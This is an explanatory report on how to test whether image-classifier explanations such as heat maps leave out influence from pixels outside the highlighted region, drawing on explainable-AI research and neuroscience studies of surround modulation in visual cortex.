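# Testing whether an explanation leaves out influence from outside the region it highlights

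## What does it mean for an explanation to leave an influence out?

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to show people why a model produced a particular output. A model is a trained program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into an output. Large models contain millions of learned parameters, too many to read through, so many explanations pick out part of the input and present it as the basis of the decision. For photographs, the explanation is usually a heat map, an overlay that colours the pixels a method rates as important.

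In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) collected 362 publications that propose ways to measure the quality of an explanation and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Eighteen of the groups directly target fidelity, or how well an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning. An explanation lacks fidelity if it points to something the model ignored or, less visibly, if it points to only part of what influenced the model.

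Suppose a program that identifies bird species from photographs answers "goldfinch", and the explanation outlines the bird's head. The head is the highlighted region, and everything else in the photograph, including the wings, branch and sky, is the outside. If the branch helped to produce the answer, the explanation has left an influence out. The auditor is anyone who wants to know how far to trust the outline, perhaps a developer or a regulator, and can usually give the model altered photographs and see how the answer changes.

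The area outside the highlighted region includes only the rest of the input. The training data and the electricity supply also helped to produce the answer, but nobody expects a heat map to show them. Philosophers illustrate the difficulty of choosing which causes to mention with a struck match. People name the striking as the cause of the flame and don't mention the oxygen, though the match would not have lit without it. *The Metaphysics of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) describes a traditional view that this choice only reflects what people find noteworthy, and that scientists from a planet without oxygen might well name the oxygen. An auditor can avoid this dispute by fixing the list of candidate influences in advance, as the pixels, words or columns of one input.

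Real bird classifiers have this problem. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, studied networks that compare patches of a photograph with patterns learned from training photographs and then draw a box around the best match. Users usually assume that the match depends only on what is in the box. In one photograph, changing the background at the upper left, outside the box, moved the box. Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, report that the accuracy of ProtoPNet, the original network of this type, fell from 76.4 to 68.2 percent after an algorithm altered only pixels outside the box.

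### Attribution scores and baselines

Many heat maps are drawn from a list of attribution scores, one for each feature of the input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table). Each score is the part of the model's output assigned to that feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method that splits an output this way needs a reference to compare the input with. Most of these methods divide up the difference *f(x) − f(x′)*, where *f* is the model, *x* the input and *x′* the reference.

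The reference, or baseline, is a neutral value that stands for a feature being absent. It may be zero, an average over the data or a blurred copy of the image, and the choice affects the result. If the baseline is all black, a black feather already matches it, so a method that measures change from the baseline finds none there. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They also warn against reading attribution scores as causal effects, because most methods compute associations relative to the chosen reference, and these are causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

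Turning scores into a highlighted region also requires choosing a cutoff. Sacha and colleagues describe a box drawn around the top tenth of values on the network's similarity map. A pixel just below the cutoff can fall outside the box even though its value is almost as high as that of a pixel inside, so some influence may be left out only because of where the cutoff was set.

### Sufficiency and necessity

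An auditor who wants a causal answer has to change the input. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, do this by masking, which means overwriting pixels with a fixed value. If the model still answers "goldfinch" when only the head is visible, the head is sufficient in their basic sense. If it stops answering "goldfinch" when the head alone is masked, the head is necessary. (They also require the region to be minimal, with no smaller part of it that would do.)

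Masking everything outside the highlighted region tests only one version of the outside. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that was enough for a standard classifier to label a photograph "ladybug" with the rest masked. When they restored a few more pixels from the same photograph, the label changed to "newt", even though the classifier labeled the full photograph "ladybug". A useful definition of sufficiency therefore has to state a range of changes to the outside and require that the decision stay the same under all of them while the highlighted region is fixed. Logicians use a strict version, which requires the decision to stay the same for every possible value of the other features. Necessity means that changing the highlighted region changes the decision.

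Both notions also come in degrees. "Goldfinch only if the head is there" and "no head, no goldfinch" are logically equivalent, but *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) notes that they correspond to different probabilities. The first is the share of "goldfinch" answers for which the head was visible, and the second is the share of headless photographs that got some other answer. An auditor who reports that a region is "90 percent necessary" should say which one they measured.

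### One word, several properties

The technical literature already gives the word "complete" several meanings other than the natural one, that an explanation leaves nothing out.

- In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), completeness is a rule of addition: the attribution scores must add up to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline.
- Kelly and Chockler call a set of pixels complete if it is both sufficient and necessary. They mention an older use as well, in which a heat map is complete if one can recover the model's output from the map and the image together.
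- *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) cites a version from logic by Darwiche and Hirth. Their "complete reason" joins all the sufficient reasons for a decision with "or".
- The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, DFKI, asks in its online catalogue of metrics whether an explanation is complete enough to be a sufficient reason for the output. One test there collects other inputs with an equivalent explanation and counts how many of them got the same prediction.
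- For explanations that name internal parts of a network, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a completeness test that replaces the internal variables outside the explanation with values drawn from a baseline distribution.

In the rest of this report, "complete" means only that an explanation leaves out nothing in the input that influenced the decision. We call the rule of addition the "sum property". "Circuit completeness" is the measured extent to which a proposed set of network components includes all those that produce a behaviour. These properties are distinct. For example, a list of scores can have the sum property, but the box drawn from it can still be incomplete because it shows only the top few.

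### Actual and possible influence

"Did the branch matter?" can mean two things. An auditor may want to know whether the outside, as it appears in this photograph, affected this decision, or whether some different outside could have changed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related distinction between causation proper, as in "the drought caused the famine", and influence between variables, as in the claim that how much one waters a plant influences how tall it grows. The claim about watering can be true of a plant that nobody has watered yet.

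The ProtoPNet figures show that the background can influence the network's answer. The algorithm searched for background changes that would weaken the best match, and the drop in accuracy of 8.2 percentage points means that such changes exist and sometimes turn a right answer into a wrong one. The figures don't show whether the original backgrounds contributed to the original answers.

Even the seemingly more modest question of actual influence leaves the relevant population unspecified. Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, argued that the distinction between operative causes and mere background is a fact about the world, not about human interests. In his example, many things could have altered the eye colour of a laboratory population of fruit flies, but only one gene actually varied among them, so that gene was the actual difference maker. Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference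 Making Actually Different?*, replied that the choice of population partly determines what the cause will be, because it settles which alternatives count (another variant of the gene, but not a missing protein).

Northcott's objection looks right. "The sky affected the answer" is short for "this sky, compared with some other sky, affected the answer". The comparison may be a grey patch, an average sky or the sky of a different photograph, and the result can differ between them. To accept the objection, an auditor only has to choose one comparison and report which one it was.

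### Driving, modulatory and redundant influence

Influence from outside can work in more than one way, and a test that catches one kind may be blind to another.

A driving influence changes the output even when the highlighted region is absent. For example, the classifier still outputs "snow bunting" when the bird is erased and only a snowfield is left.

A modulatory influence has no effect alone but changes how much the highlighted region counts. For example, a pale sky is not evidence for any species by itself, but it makes the same dark head count for less.

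The terms "driving" and "modulatory" come from neuroscience. Driving inputs make a neuron fire, while modulatory inputs mainly adjust its responsiveness, according to *Spectrotemporal signatures of driving- and modulatory circuits across cortical and subcortical networks*. *Apical Function in Neocortical Pyramidal Cells* gives the example of reading an ambiguous symbol printed between an A and a C. The neighbouring letters help determine what the reader takes the symbol to be, but the reader needs only the symbol to see something there. The same paper cautions that "modulatory" is a loose label because it covers inputs that have quite different functions.

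A redundant influence shows only when the auditor removes another cause of the same output. Suppose the model can answer "goldfinch" from either the head or the wing alone. Masking the wing changes nothing while the head is visible, so the auditor has to mask the head as well to see the wing's effect. The wing is also a driving influence, because it can produce the answer by itself, so the categories overlap. Two features outside the highlighted region can also be redundant with each other, and then altering them one at a time reveals neither influence.

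Whether a redundant feature influenced the decision, or merely would have, is open to dispute. The encyclopedia gives the case of Patricia, who has a terminal disease and dies of an accidental overdose of morphine. Nearly everyone judges that the morphine was a cause of her death and the disease was not, even though she would have died anyway. If a program checks the head first and stops there, the head is much like the morphine and the wing is much like the disease. The comparison fails if the program adds up evidence from both. The definition of an actual cause that Kelly and Chockler take from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern handles this second program sensibly. It looks for a smallest set of features whose change would have altered the outcome, with some other features held at their actual values if necessary. The head and the wing meet this condition only as a pair, but by Halpern's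 convention each part of a cause counts as a cause. On that reading, an explanation that outlines only the head is incomplete.

### A numerical example

A model with two features is enough to make most of these distinctions exact. Suppose a lender's model scores applications by the rule

score = 10 × inside / (1 + outside)

and approves any application that scores 4 or more. "Inside" is the highlighted feature, say income, and "outside" is a feature the explanation does not mention, say existing debt. The application has inside = 1 and outside = 1, and a value of 0 stands for absence.

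| Features present | Calculation | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 × 1 / (1 + 1) | 5 | approve |
| Inside alone | 10 × 1 / (1 + 0) | 10 | approve |
| Outside alone | 10 × 0 / (1 + 1) | 0 | refuse |
| Neither | 10 × 0 / (1 + 0) | 0 | refuse |

The explanation names only income, and it passes both masking tests. Income alone gets an approval, so it is sufficient against a baseline of zero. The application fails without income, so income is also necessary. The explanation is therefore complete by Kelly and Chockler's basic definition, even though the debt cut the score from 10 to 5. They recognized this gap and added a stricter grade for explanations that also reproduce the model's original confidence. In one of their examples, a photograph of a washbasin, the model gave a sufficient and necessary set of pixels a confidence of about 0.76 but gave the whole photograph only 0.6,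 so something in the remaining pixels lowered the confidence. They had to include 82 percent of the image before the confidence matched.

Compared with no debt, the actual debt lowered the score from 10 to 5. Both scores mean approval, so an auditor who removes the debt and records only the verdict will notice no change. A different debt could have reversed the verdict. With outside = 3, the score is 2.5 and the lender refuses. Compared with that debt, the actual one doubled the score.

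Now suppose the auditor tests the debt alone, with income set to 0. The score is 0 with or without the debt, whatever its size, because the rule is then dividing zero. The test therefore shows no influence, although the same debt halves the score when there is income. The debt's influence is purely modulatory, and an experimenter who maps a visual neuron by showing it one small stimulus at a time can miss such an influence for the same reason.

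## How did neuroscientists find influence from outside a neuron's receptive field?

To map a neuron in the visual system, an experimenter shows an animal small shapes on a screen, one at a time and in many positions, and records the neuron's spikes, the brief electrical pulses it fires. Le Bec, Troncoso and colleagues (2022), in *Horizontal connectivity in V1*, did this with anaesthetized cats, flashing single light and dark squares on a grey background for 16 to 34 milliseconds each until they had covered a grid. The positions where a square produces spikes make up the neuron's classical receptive field. Researchers measure its size in degrees of visual angle. A thumb held at arm's length covers about two degrees.

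Most of the evidence comes from V1, the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. A V1 neuron typically responds best to an edge or stripes at one orientation, so experimenters look for that orientation early in a recording and use it in later tests.

The definition of a neuron's receptive field as the region where a well-chosen stimulus makes the neuron fire goes back to the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel in 1959. *Circuits and Mechanisms for Surround Modulation in Visual Cortex* (Angelucci, Bijanzadeh and colleagues, 2017) traces this definition to the practice of testing neurons with isolated stimuli, although a natural scene stimulates the whole retina at once. Experimenters who showed one stimulus at a time missed the influence of the surround, the region beyond the classical receptive field, because a stimulus there usually produces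 no spikes by itself and only raises or lowers the response to another stimulus.

Neuroscientists gradually discovered the influence of the surround, the area outside a neuron's receptive field. McIlwain described surround effects in the retina in 1964, and Hubel and Wiesel described them in the visual cortex a year later. In 1972 Blakemore and Tobin reported "lateral inhibition between orientation detectors" in the cat's cortex, meaning that stripes outside the receptive field could reduce the response to stripes inside it. Maffei and Fiorentini wrote in 1976 about the "unresponsive regions" of receptive fields, which seem to have no effect when tested alone. By 1985 there was enough work for Allman, Miezin and McGuinness to review responses from beyond the classical receptive field. Researchers have since found similar effects in hearing, touch and smell.

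### Growing patches, rings and squares

The standard way to reveal the surround is to enlarge a stimulus. Cavanaugh, Bair and Movshon (2002), in *Nature and Interaction of Signals From the Receptive Field Center and Surround*, recorded from 352 V1 neurons in 19 anaesthetized macaque monkeys. For each neuron, they found the orientation, stripe width and drift rate of a grating (a pattern of stripes) that produced the strongest response. Then they centred a round patch of that grating on the receptive field and varied the patch's diameter from 0.15 to 15.7 degrees.

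As the patch grew, the firing rate usually rose to a peak, fell, and levelled off. In one neuron the peak came at 1.3 degrees. The added stripes were exactly the kind the neuron responded to best, yet beyond that size they lowered its firing rate. Cavanaugh and colleagues expressed the loss as a fraction of the peak:

suppression = (peak response − response to the largest patches) / peak response

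The 305 neurons lost an average of 38 percent. Of these, 260 lost more than 10 percent, and a few lost nothing.

The team couldn't tell from a falling curve what the outer stripes would do alone, so they also showed rings. The outer edge of the ring stayed at the limit of the display while the hole in the middle widened. When the hole was tiny, the neuron responded much as it did to a full patch. As the hole took up more of the receptive field, the rate dropped until the neuron fired no more than it did at rest. The distant stripes therefore reduced the response to a central patch but produced no response without one, the pattern the previous section called modulatory. Of 106 neurons with enough resting activity to judge, large patches pushed only two below their resting rate. This also fits the modulatory pattern, because more neurons should have fallen below that rate if the surround had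 simply taken spikes away.

A growing patch changes the total amount of pattern on the screen as well as its extent. Zhu, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Dependence of contextual modulation in macaque V1 on interlaminar signal flow*, avoided this by changing only the parts of the image far from the receptive field. They showed two anaesthetized macaques a large square, eight degrees on a side, with one edge running through the receptive fields of the recorded neurons. In a second display, the square lay on the other side of that edge and the colours of square and background were swapped, so the edge looked the same. The two displays were identical over an area of 8 by 16 degrees and differed only beyond it.

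Of 621 neurons, 133 (21.4 percent) fired at different rates for the two displays, but only 37 did so regardless of which side of the edge was lighter. The proportion of neurons that fired differently ranged from 8.4 to 28.2 percent across four recordings, and the lowest figure is not far above the 5 percent expected by chance at the threshold Zhu and colleagues used. But in every recording, the neurons as a group favoured one side of the object, which is hard to explain by chance.

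### Match, strength and timing

In primates, the surround can extend 12.5 degrees or more from the centre of the receptive field, according to Angelucci and colleagues, although more distant stimuli affect the response less. By comparison, the receptive fields that Cavanaugh and colleagues measured near the centre of gaze averaged 0.8 degrees across.

The content of the surround matters as much as its location. Suppression is strongest when the stripes outside the field match those inside in orientation, width, direction and speed. Perpendicular stripes suppress less and sometimes increase the response. Small line segments that lie end to end across the border of the field can also increase it. As a result, neurons tend to respond more where the scene changes, such as at the boundary of an object or the edge of a texture, than in the middle of a uniform pattern.

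A surround suppresses a neuron most when its orientation matches that of the stimulus inside the receptive field, even if the neuron responds best to a different orientation. For example, a neuron might respond best to vertical stripes and more weakly to stripes tilted by 30 degrees. When the tilted stripes are in the receptive field, the most suppressive surround is also tilted by 30 degrees. This holds only if the tilted stripes make the neuron fire when they appear alone. Because the effect of an outside pattern depends on what is inside the receptive field, nobody could list outside patterns with a fixed effect for each.

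Obeid and Miller (2025), in *Stabilized Supralinear Network Model of Responses to Surround Stimuli*, discuss a related effect with plaids, which are two gratings laid over each other. A surround that matches one of the gratings mainly reduces that grating's part of the response. Their simulated patch of cortex, with one excitatory and one inhibitory cell at each point of a 75-by-75 grid, reproduced both this effect and suppression that follows the orientation of the central stimulus. When they removed some aspects of the connections, the plaid effect remained but the suppression no longer followed the central orientation. They concluded that the two effects are independent, contrary to an earlier proposal that a single mechanism produces both. A simulation can show that the effects are separable in principle, but not whether they have separate causes in a real cortex.

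Stimuli in the surround can lower or raise a neuron's response. When a high-contrast stimulus strongly activates the receptive field, adding a stimulus in the surround lowers the response. When the central stimulus is faint or doesn't match the neuron's preferred orientation or size, a weak surround stimulus can raise the response, though a strong one still lowers it. An experimenter who tested only high-contrast, well-matched central stimuli would have wrongly concluded that the surround always suppresses the response.

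Researchers also measured when the suppression begins. The earliest suppression doesn't depend on the orientation of the surround, and in many neurons it starts as soon as the response does. The part that does depend on orientation arrives about 10 to 30 milliseconds later. Angelucci and colleagues' working hypothesis is that several sets of connections contribute: fast signals on the way in from the eye, sideways connections within V1, and slower feedback from higher visual areas. Only the feedback would explain the most distant effects. Researchers agree that the suppression occurs, but still disagree about which circuits produce it and whether a suppressed neuron receives more inhibition or less excitation.

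The surround can also change when a neuron fires. Le Bec and colleagues flashed a series of striped patches that approached the receptive field from outside, ending with a patch at its centre. The spikes came earlier if the patches and their path both lined up with the neuron's preferred orientation. The effect was greatest at apparent speeds of 150 to 250 degrees per second, about as fast as the image moves during a rapid eye movement. Counting spikes over a long interval could easily miss this change.

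### Division and subtraction

A surround could lower a neuron's response by subtraction or by division. Subtraction would remove the same number of spikes however strongly the centre is responding, while division would remove a fixed share, so a strong response would lose more spikes than a weak one. To tell these apart, Cavanaugh and colleagues recorded from 66 neurons while independently varying the contrast of a central patch and a surrounding ring. They compared one subtractive model with two divisive models, one that scales the response itself and another that in effect lowers the contrast of the central stimulus.

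Subtraction gave the best fit for fewer than a quarter of the neurons, but all three models fitted most neurons adequately. Their average errors were close, at 2.15 and 2.24 for the two kinds of division and 2.38 for subtraction. Cavanaugh and colleagues chose division partly because earlier experiments had also supported it.

They then wrote the response to a round patch as a ratio:

R(x) = k_c L_c(x) / (1 + k_s L_s(x))

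The terms are as follows.

- R(x) is the neuron's response to a patch of diameter x.
- L_c(x) is the activity of the centre mechanism, which excites the neuron. The model assumes a bell-shaped curve of sensitivity, highest in the middle of the receptive field. L_c(x) is the square of the area under that curve out to the edge of the patch, so it rises quickly and then levels off.
- L_s(x) is the activity of the surround mechanism, calculated the same way from a wider curve. On average the surround curve was about 2.5 times as wide as the centre curve.
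- k_c and k_s are the gains, the strengths of the two mechanisms. Both grow with contrast.
- The 1 in the denominator leaves the centre's response unchanged when the surround is inactive.

L_c(x) is [(2/√π) ∫ exp(−(y/w_c)²) dy]², where the integral runs from 0 to x and w_c is the width of the bell curve. L_s(x) is the same formula with a wider bell curve, of width w_s.

To see how the formula produces the peak and the fall, suppose a small patch gives L_c = 0.8 and L_s = 0.2, and a large patch gives 1 for both.

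| Contrast | Gains | Small patch | Large patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | k_c = 100, k_s = 2 | 80 / 1.4 = 57 | 100 / 3 = 33 |
| Low | k_c = 20, k_s = 0.1 | 16 / 1.02 = 16 | 20 / 1.1 = 18 |

Enlarging the patch lowers the response at high contrast. At low contrast it raises the response slightly, because the surround is then so weak that the extra excitation from the fringes of the centre outweighs it. Both mechanisms keep their size, and the surround remains suppressive. The formula has the same form as the lending rule in the previous section, so here too the outside has no effect when the inside is absent.

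The formula summarizes responses to gratings, and Cavanaugh and colleagues did not offer it as a description of how cells or synapses carry out the division. Extending it to ordinary pictures takes extra assumptions. In *Contextual Modulation is Related to Efficiency in a Spiking Network Model*, Sharifian, Heikkinen and colleagues (2016) used it to predict V1 activity for 20 photographs of natural scenes. They passed each photograph through 80 filters to get a map of local contrast and kept the two gains fixed, although in the monkey data the gains changed with contrast. They compared these predictions with the output of a simulated visual cortex. Versions of the simulation that matched the predictions more closely also tended to use fewer spikes and carry more information per spike. This suggests a reason for the surround to exist, but because the simulation was compared with predictions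 rather than recorded activity, the result doesn't test whether the formula holds for photographs.

### Where does the receptive field end?

Identifying influence from outside a receptive field requires a boundary, and its location depends on how it is measured. The oldest method maps the minimum response field, the area where a small bar or edge produces spikes when it appears alone. Another method enlarges a patch to measure the summation field, which Cavanaugh and colleagues defined as the smallest diameter that produced at least 95 percent of the peak response. The ring experiment gives a third estimate, the diameter of the hole at which the response falls to 5 percent of the peak or less.

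| Measure | Approximate average diameter (summation field at high contrast = 1) |
|---|---|
| Minimum response field, small bar alone | 0.5 |
| Summation field, high contrast | 1 |
| Ring with a widening hole | 1.5 |
| Summation field, lowest contrast (6 percent) | 2.5 |

These proportions come from different subsets of the neurons and are only a rough guide. Even so, the largest average diameter is about five times the smallest. The summation field also grew as the animal kept looking, reaching 1.8 times its initial size after about three seconds. One neuron gave nearly the same average rate for a patch of 0.69 degrees as for one of 2.78 degrees (13.8 and 14.1 spikes per second), but the two responses changed differently over time. The response to the small patch began strongly and faded within two seconds, while the response to the large patch began lower and lasted.

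In the neuron with a summation field of 1.3 degrees, the ring method put the edge at 2.7 degrees. Stripes in the zone between 1.3 and 2.7 degrees could lower or raise the response, depending on what else the neuron was shown. When the team added stripes there to the best central patch, the response fell by 20 percent. When they added the same stripes to a more distant ring that had no effect alone, the neuron began to fire at about 30 percent of its maximum. More than half of the neurons tested with rings had such a zone.

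Cavanaugh and colleagues tested whether the receptive field really expanded at low contrast by fitting three versions of the formula to 79 neurons. In the first version only the strength of the centre could vary with contrast, in the second the strengths of both centre and surround could vary, and in the third the width of the centre could vary too. The second version described the data best after they accounted for the number of adjustable parameters. So the measured edge of the receptive field can move a long way even when the widths of the underlying centre and surround stay the same.

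Several groups had reported that stimuli outside the receptive field could increase a neuron's response. Cavanaugh and colleagues pointed out that these groups had used the minimum response field, which leaves out fringes too weak to cause spikes alone. A summation measure includes those fringes in the field. The facilitation was real, but some of it counted as coming from outside only because the groups had used a narrower definition of the field. Angelucci and colleagues call the ambiguous zone (the area between the high-contrast and low-contrast summation fields) the near surround, and everything beyond it the far surround.

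The size of a receptive field also depends on which output is measured. A neuron fires only when its internal voltage crosses a threshold, but an electrode inside the cell can detect smaller changes. Le Bec and colleagues therefore distinguish the area where stimuli produce spikes from a larger area where they shift the voltage. They reproduce earlier recordings in which rings of stripes changed a cell's voltage even when the ring's inner edge was 5.6 or 10.3 degrees from the centre of the field. The more distant ring had a weaker and later effect. In cats, the field defined by voltage can be up to five times larger than the one defined by spikes. The same surround stimulus can therefore drive the voltage while only modulating the firing rate.

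### Can the surround make a neuron fire alone?

For decades, the standard view was that a stimulus entirely outside a neuron's classical receptive field could not make it fire, and Zhu and colleagues still say this of V1. Experiments on mice have complicated that view. *Figure-ground perception in the awake mouse and neuronal activity* (*Scientific Reports*, 2018) reports that many V1 neurons fired, after a delay, when mice were shown a grating with a grey hole placed so that all the stripes lay outside the neurons' classical receptive fields. The researchers suggested that the mice may have seen a grey figure on a striped background, but they did not test what the animals perceived.

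In 2020 neuroscientists argued that many mouse V1 neurons have a second receptive field surrounding the first. They covered the classical receptive field with a grey disc and filled the area around it with drifting stripes. Excitatory neurons in the upper layers of V1 responded about as strongly to this display as to an ordinary patch of stripes, but they responded later. Their responses to the display weakened under anaesthesia and when the team silenced higher visual areas. Neurons in the layer that receives most of the input from the eyes lacked the second field. The team concluded that feedback from higher areas drives the second field, and that this field may help a neuron estimate what is missing from its own part of the scene.

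Cuevas and colleagues, in *Stimulus-specificity of surround-induced responses in primary visual cortex*, accept that the surround can make mouse neurons fire but doubt this interpretation. Their first worry was that the grey discs used in 2020 were too small to keep the stripes out of the neurons' receptive fields. The strongest responses came with discs of about 15 degrees, roughly the size of a mouse's receptive field, and some of the neurons had fields centred up to 10 degrees away from the disc. The 2020 team had anticipated something like this and had found that the effect survived blurred edges and a finer map of the receptive fields. Cuevas and colleagues tested it more directly by enlarging the grey patch to as much as 90 degrees. V1 neurons still fired above their resting rate, but firing fell in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eye and the cortex, so the extra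 activity in V1 can't have arrived by the usual route from the eye.

Cuevas and colleagues then varied the surround to find out what the response might represent. If a neuron were estimating the hidden part of a grating, it should respond more strongly when the surround made that part easier to guess. But the neurons also fired when two gratings with perpendicular stripes met behind the patch, when the surround was random noise, and when it was plain black or white. A grey patch on a white background and a white patch on a grey background also gave responses of similar size and delay. Cuevas and colleagues concluded that the neurons respond mainly to the grey patch itself. On their account, activity starts at the edge of the patch and spreads inward, which would explain why the delay grew as they enlarged the patch. The grey patch would then be a visual stimulus, even though it was supposed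 to leave the receptive field empty.

*eLife* published the work alongside its reviewers' comments, which identified several weak points. The recordings from the relay came from only two animals. The statistics mostly pooled neurons from all recordings, although neurons recorded together tend to vary together. The researchers replied that they had compared each neuron with itself under different displays and that the main effects appeared in individual sessions. A reviewer accepted this for the paired comparisons but still thought some of the other statistics should account for the grouping. Another concern was that the displays might have made the mice move, so the researchers analyzed face movements and found no significant difference between conditions.

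The reviewer objected to the central claim because, in a version of the experiment with rectangular patches, they could see no response above the resting rate at the largest widths, 75 and 90 degrees. The authors replied that such wide rectangles leave less surround on the screen, that the early part of the response was still elevated, and that the result at 90 degrees did not warrant a strong interpretation. This is a fair reply about one data point, but it means that the claim about very large patches rests mainly on the circular ones. Another reviewer had found the first version of the paper unclear about which hypotheses remained viable and, after the revision, still asked for a tighter link between hypotheses and analyses.

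The evidence that a surround can make mouse V1 neurons fire without any change inside the receptive field now looks strong, but the evidence that they are responding to the grey patch is weaker. Using the activity of neurons whose receptive fields lay within the patch, a computer program could classify the surround as moving or still, and as black or white, with high accuracy, so the response also carried information about the surround. Cuevas and colleagues allow that the neurons may be responding to both the patch and the surround. Results from monkeys also conflict. Several studies that used a ring of limited width found no such firing, while others that filled the screen found it.

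Part of the dispute arises because the two groups made different comparisons. The 2020 team based its second receptive field on a comparison with a grating that covers the whole area, including the centre. Cuevas and colleagues compared the response with activity before the stimulus, when the whole screen was grey. A neuron can pass one test and fail the other. An auditor who paints a bird grey to isolate the background's effect faces the same difficulty, since the classifier may treat the grey bird-shaped patch as evidence.

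### What an auditor can borrow

The comparison between a receptive field and the highlighted region of an explanation is only an analogy, and we can't infer anything about a bird classifier from the wiring of a monkey's cortex. The neuroscientists' methods are more useful to an auditor than their findings, because the methods address the general problem of detecting an influence that may have no effect on its own.

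The most important habit is to test the highlighted region and its surroundings together. If the explanation highlights the goldfinch's head, the auditor can make the same change to the branch twice, once with the head visible and once with it masked. If the model's score changes by different amounts, the effect of the branch depends on the head. An auditor who tests the branch only with the head masked would miss this dependence, repeating the mistake of the early mapping experiments.

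An auditor should also look for changes in both directions, and check individual results as well as the mean. If a background raises the goldfinch score in half of the photographs and lowers it equally in the other half, its average effect is zero. Checking only for drops in the score, as in the test that ProtoPNet did badly on, would miss a background that was holding the score down.

Varying the strength of both the bird's head and the background can expose an influence that a single test misses. The auditor could fade the head in steps and repeat the background test at each one. A branch that makes no difference beside a clear head may determine the classifier's answer when the head is faint, and its effect may even reverse. The choice of replacement background may matter too. In V1, the most suppressive surround resembles whatever is inside the field, so experiments with only unrelated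 patterns would have underestimated the effect. The auditor might therefore try placing a second bird's plumage next to the first, as well as plain colours and noise, though the V1 results don't predict what the classifier will do.

An auditor needs to measure the region's boundary in more than one way. They can move the cutoff that turns a heat map into an outline, or compare outlines from two explanation methods. The closest counterpart to the growing grating is a window that reveals the photograph outward from the middle of the highlighted region. The auditor plots the score at each window size, and if it peaks and then falls, something farther out is lowering it. Some pixels will lie inside the region on one measure and outside it on another, and the auditor can test these as a separate group.

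The analogy is limited because a receptive field is a measurement, while an explanation's highlighted region is a claim about the basis of a decision, even when a careful calculation produced it. A receptive field records where a certain kind of stimulus produced spikes under certain conditions, and a surround effect doesn't make that record false. But an influence from the branch counts against an explanation that highlights only the head. Gratings are also easier to test systematically than photographs. They vary in a few known ways, such as orientation, contrast and size, so an experimenter can work through them in order, but the background of a photograph can vary in far more ways than anyone could try. However, an auditor can run the same photograph through a fixed model as often as necessary, without the fatigue, movement or anaesthesia that complicate work with animals. Whether an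 artificial network has anything like a surround depends on how its designers built and trained it, and establishing that takes separate evidence.

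## Why can a highlighted image region depend on pixels outside it?

An image network combines information from across a photograph. An explanation method then takes one location in the combined result and colours the matching patch, even though the value at that location may depend heavily on other patches.

Many image networks are convolutional. Each layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, over its input and adds up the weighted values under each kernel at every position. The sums from one kernel form a new grid, called an activation map, and the network sets the negative values in it to zero. The next layer takes these maps as its input. At a few points, the network halves the width and height of the maps, usually by keeping the largest value in each two-by-two block.

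### Drawing a heat map from a late layer

VGG16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, takes photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, but the maps from its last convolutional layer have only 14 by 14 cells. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, describe how Grad-CAM, one of the most popular heat map methods, turns such maps into a picture:

1. Run the photograph through the network and keep the late activation maps.
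2. For each map, calculate how fast the score for the chosen class, say "goldfinch", would change if each cell's value rose slightly. Average these rates over all the cells, so that the whole map gets a single weight.
3. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together and set negative totals to zero.
4. Enlarge the resulting 14-by-14 grid to the size of the photograph and lay it on top as colours.

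The enlargement is misleading because it maps each cell to a patch 16 pixels wide at the corresponding position in the image, even though the cell's value depends on a much larger area.

To find out how much larger, one can count back through the layers. After one layer of three-by-three kernels, each cell depends on 3 by 3 pixels. After three such layers it depends on 7 by 7, an example given in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021). Once the network has halved its maps, neighbouring cells stand for pixels twice as far apart, so each further layer adds twice as much. Pan, DeForge and Schwartz (2023), in *Generalizing biological surround suppression based on center surround similarity*, give the general rule:

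width after a layer = width before it + (kernel width − 1) × spacing

The spacing is the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells of the layer's input. A halving step counts as a layer with a kernel of width 2. For VGG16 the rule gives these widths:

| Stage of VGG16 | Spacing (pixels) | Width at the end of the stage (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Two convolutional layers | 1 | 5 |
| Halving, then two layers | 2 | 14 |
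| Halving, then three layers | 4 | 40 |
| Halving, then three layers | 8 | 92 |
| Halving, then three layers | 16 | 196 |

A cell in the last layer can therefore depend on a square 196 pixels wide, which has about 150 times the area of the patch the heat map colours for that cell.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a version of VGG16 with every weight leading out of the bottom nine rows of the final maps fixed at zero. On a heat map, those nine rows cover the lowest 144 rows of pixels in the photograph, but only the lowest 54 pixel rows lost all influence on the output. The 90 pixel rows above them still affected it through the five remaining rows of the maps.

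Besides leaving out pixels that matter, a heat map can include pixels that cannot affect the output. This network was built to expose that second fault. Grad-CAM gave positive scores to parts of the bottom strip, which could not affect the output. The method gives each feature map one weight for all its cells, so it highlights activity anywhere in the map, even where no later layer uses it.

### Theoretical and effective receptive fields

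The 196-pixel square is the cell's theoretical receptive field, the area containing every pixel that can affect the cell's value. Pixels outside it have no effect because the network doesn't connect them to the cell. Inside the square, some pixels have much more influence than others. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured a pixel's impact by the partial derivative ∂y/∂x, the rate at which the output *y* of a unit (one cell of one activation map) changes with the pixel's value *x*. They called the region with non-negligible impact the effective receptive field.

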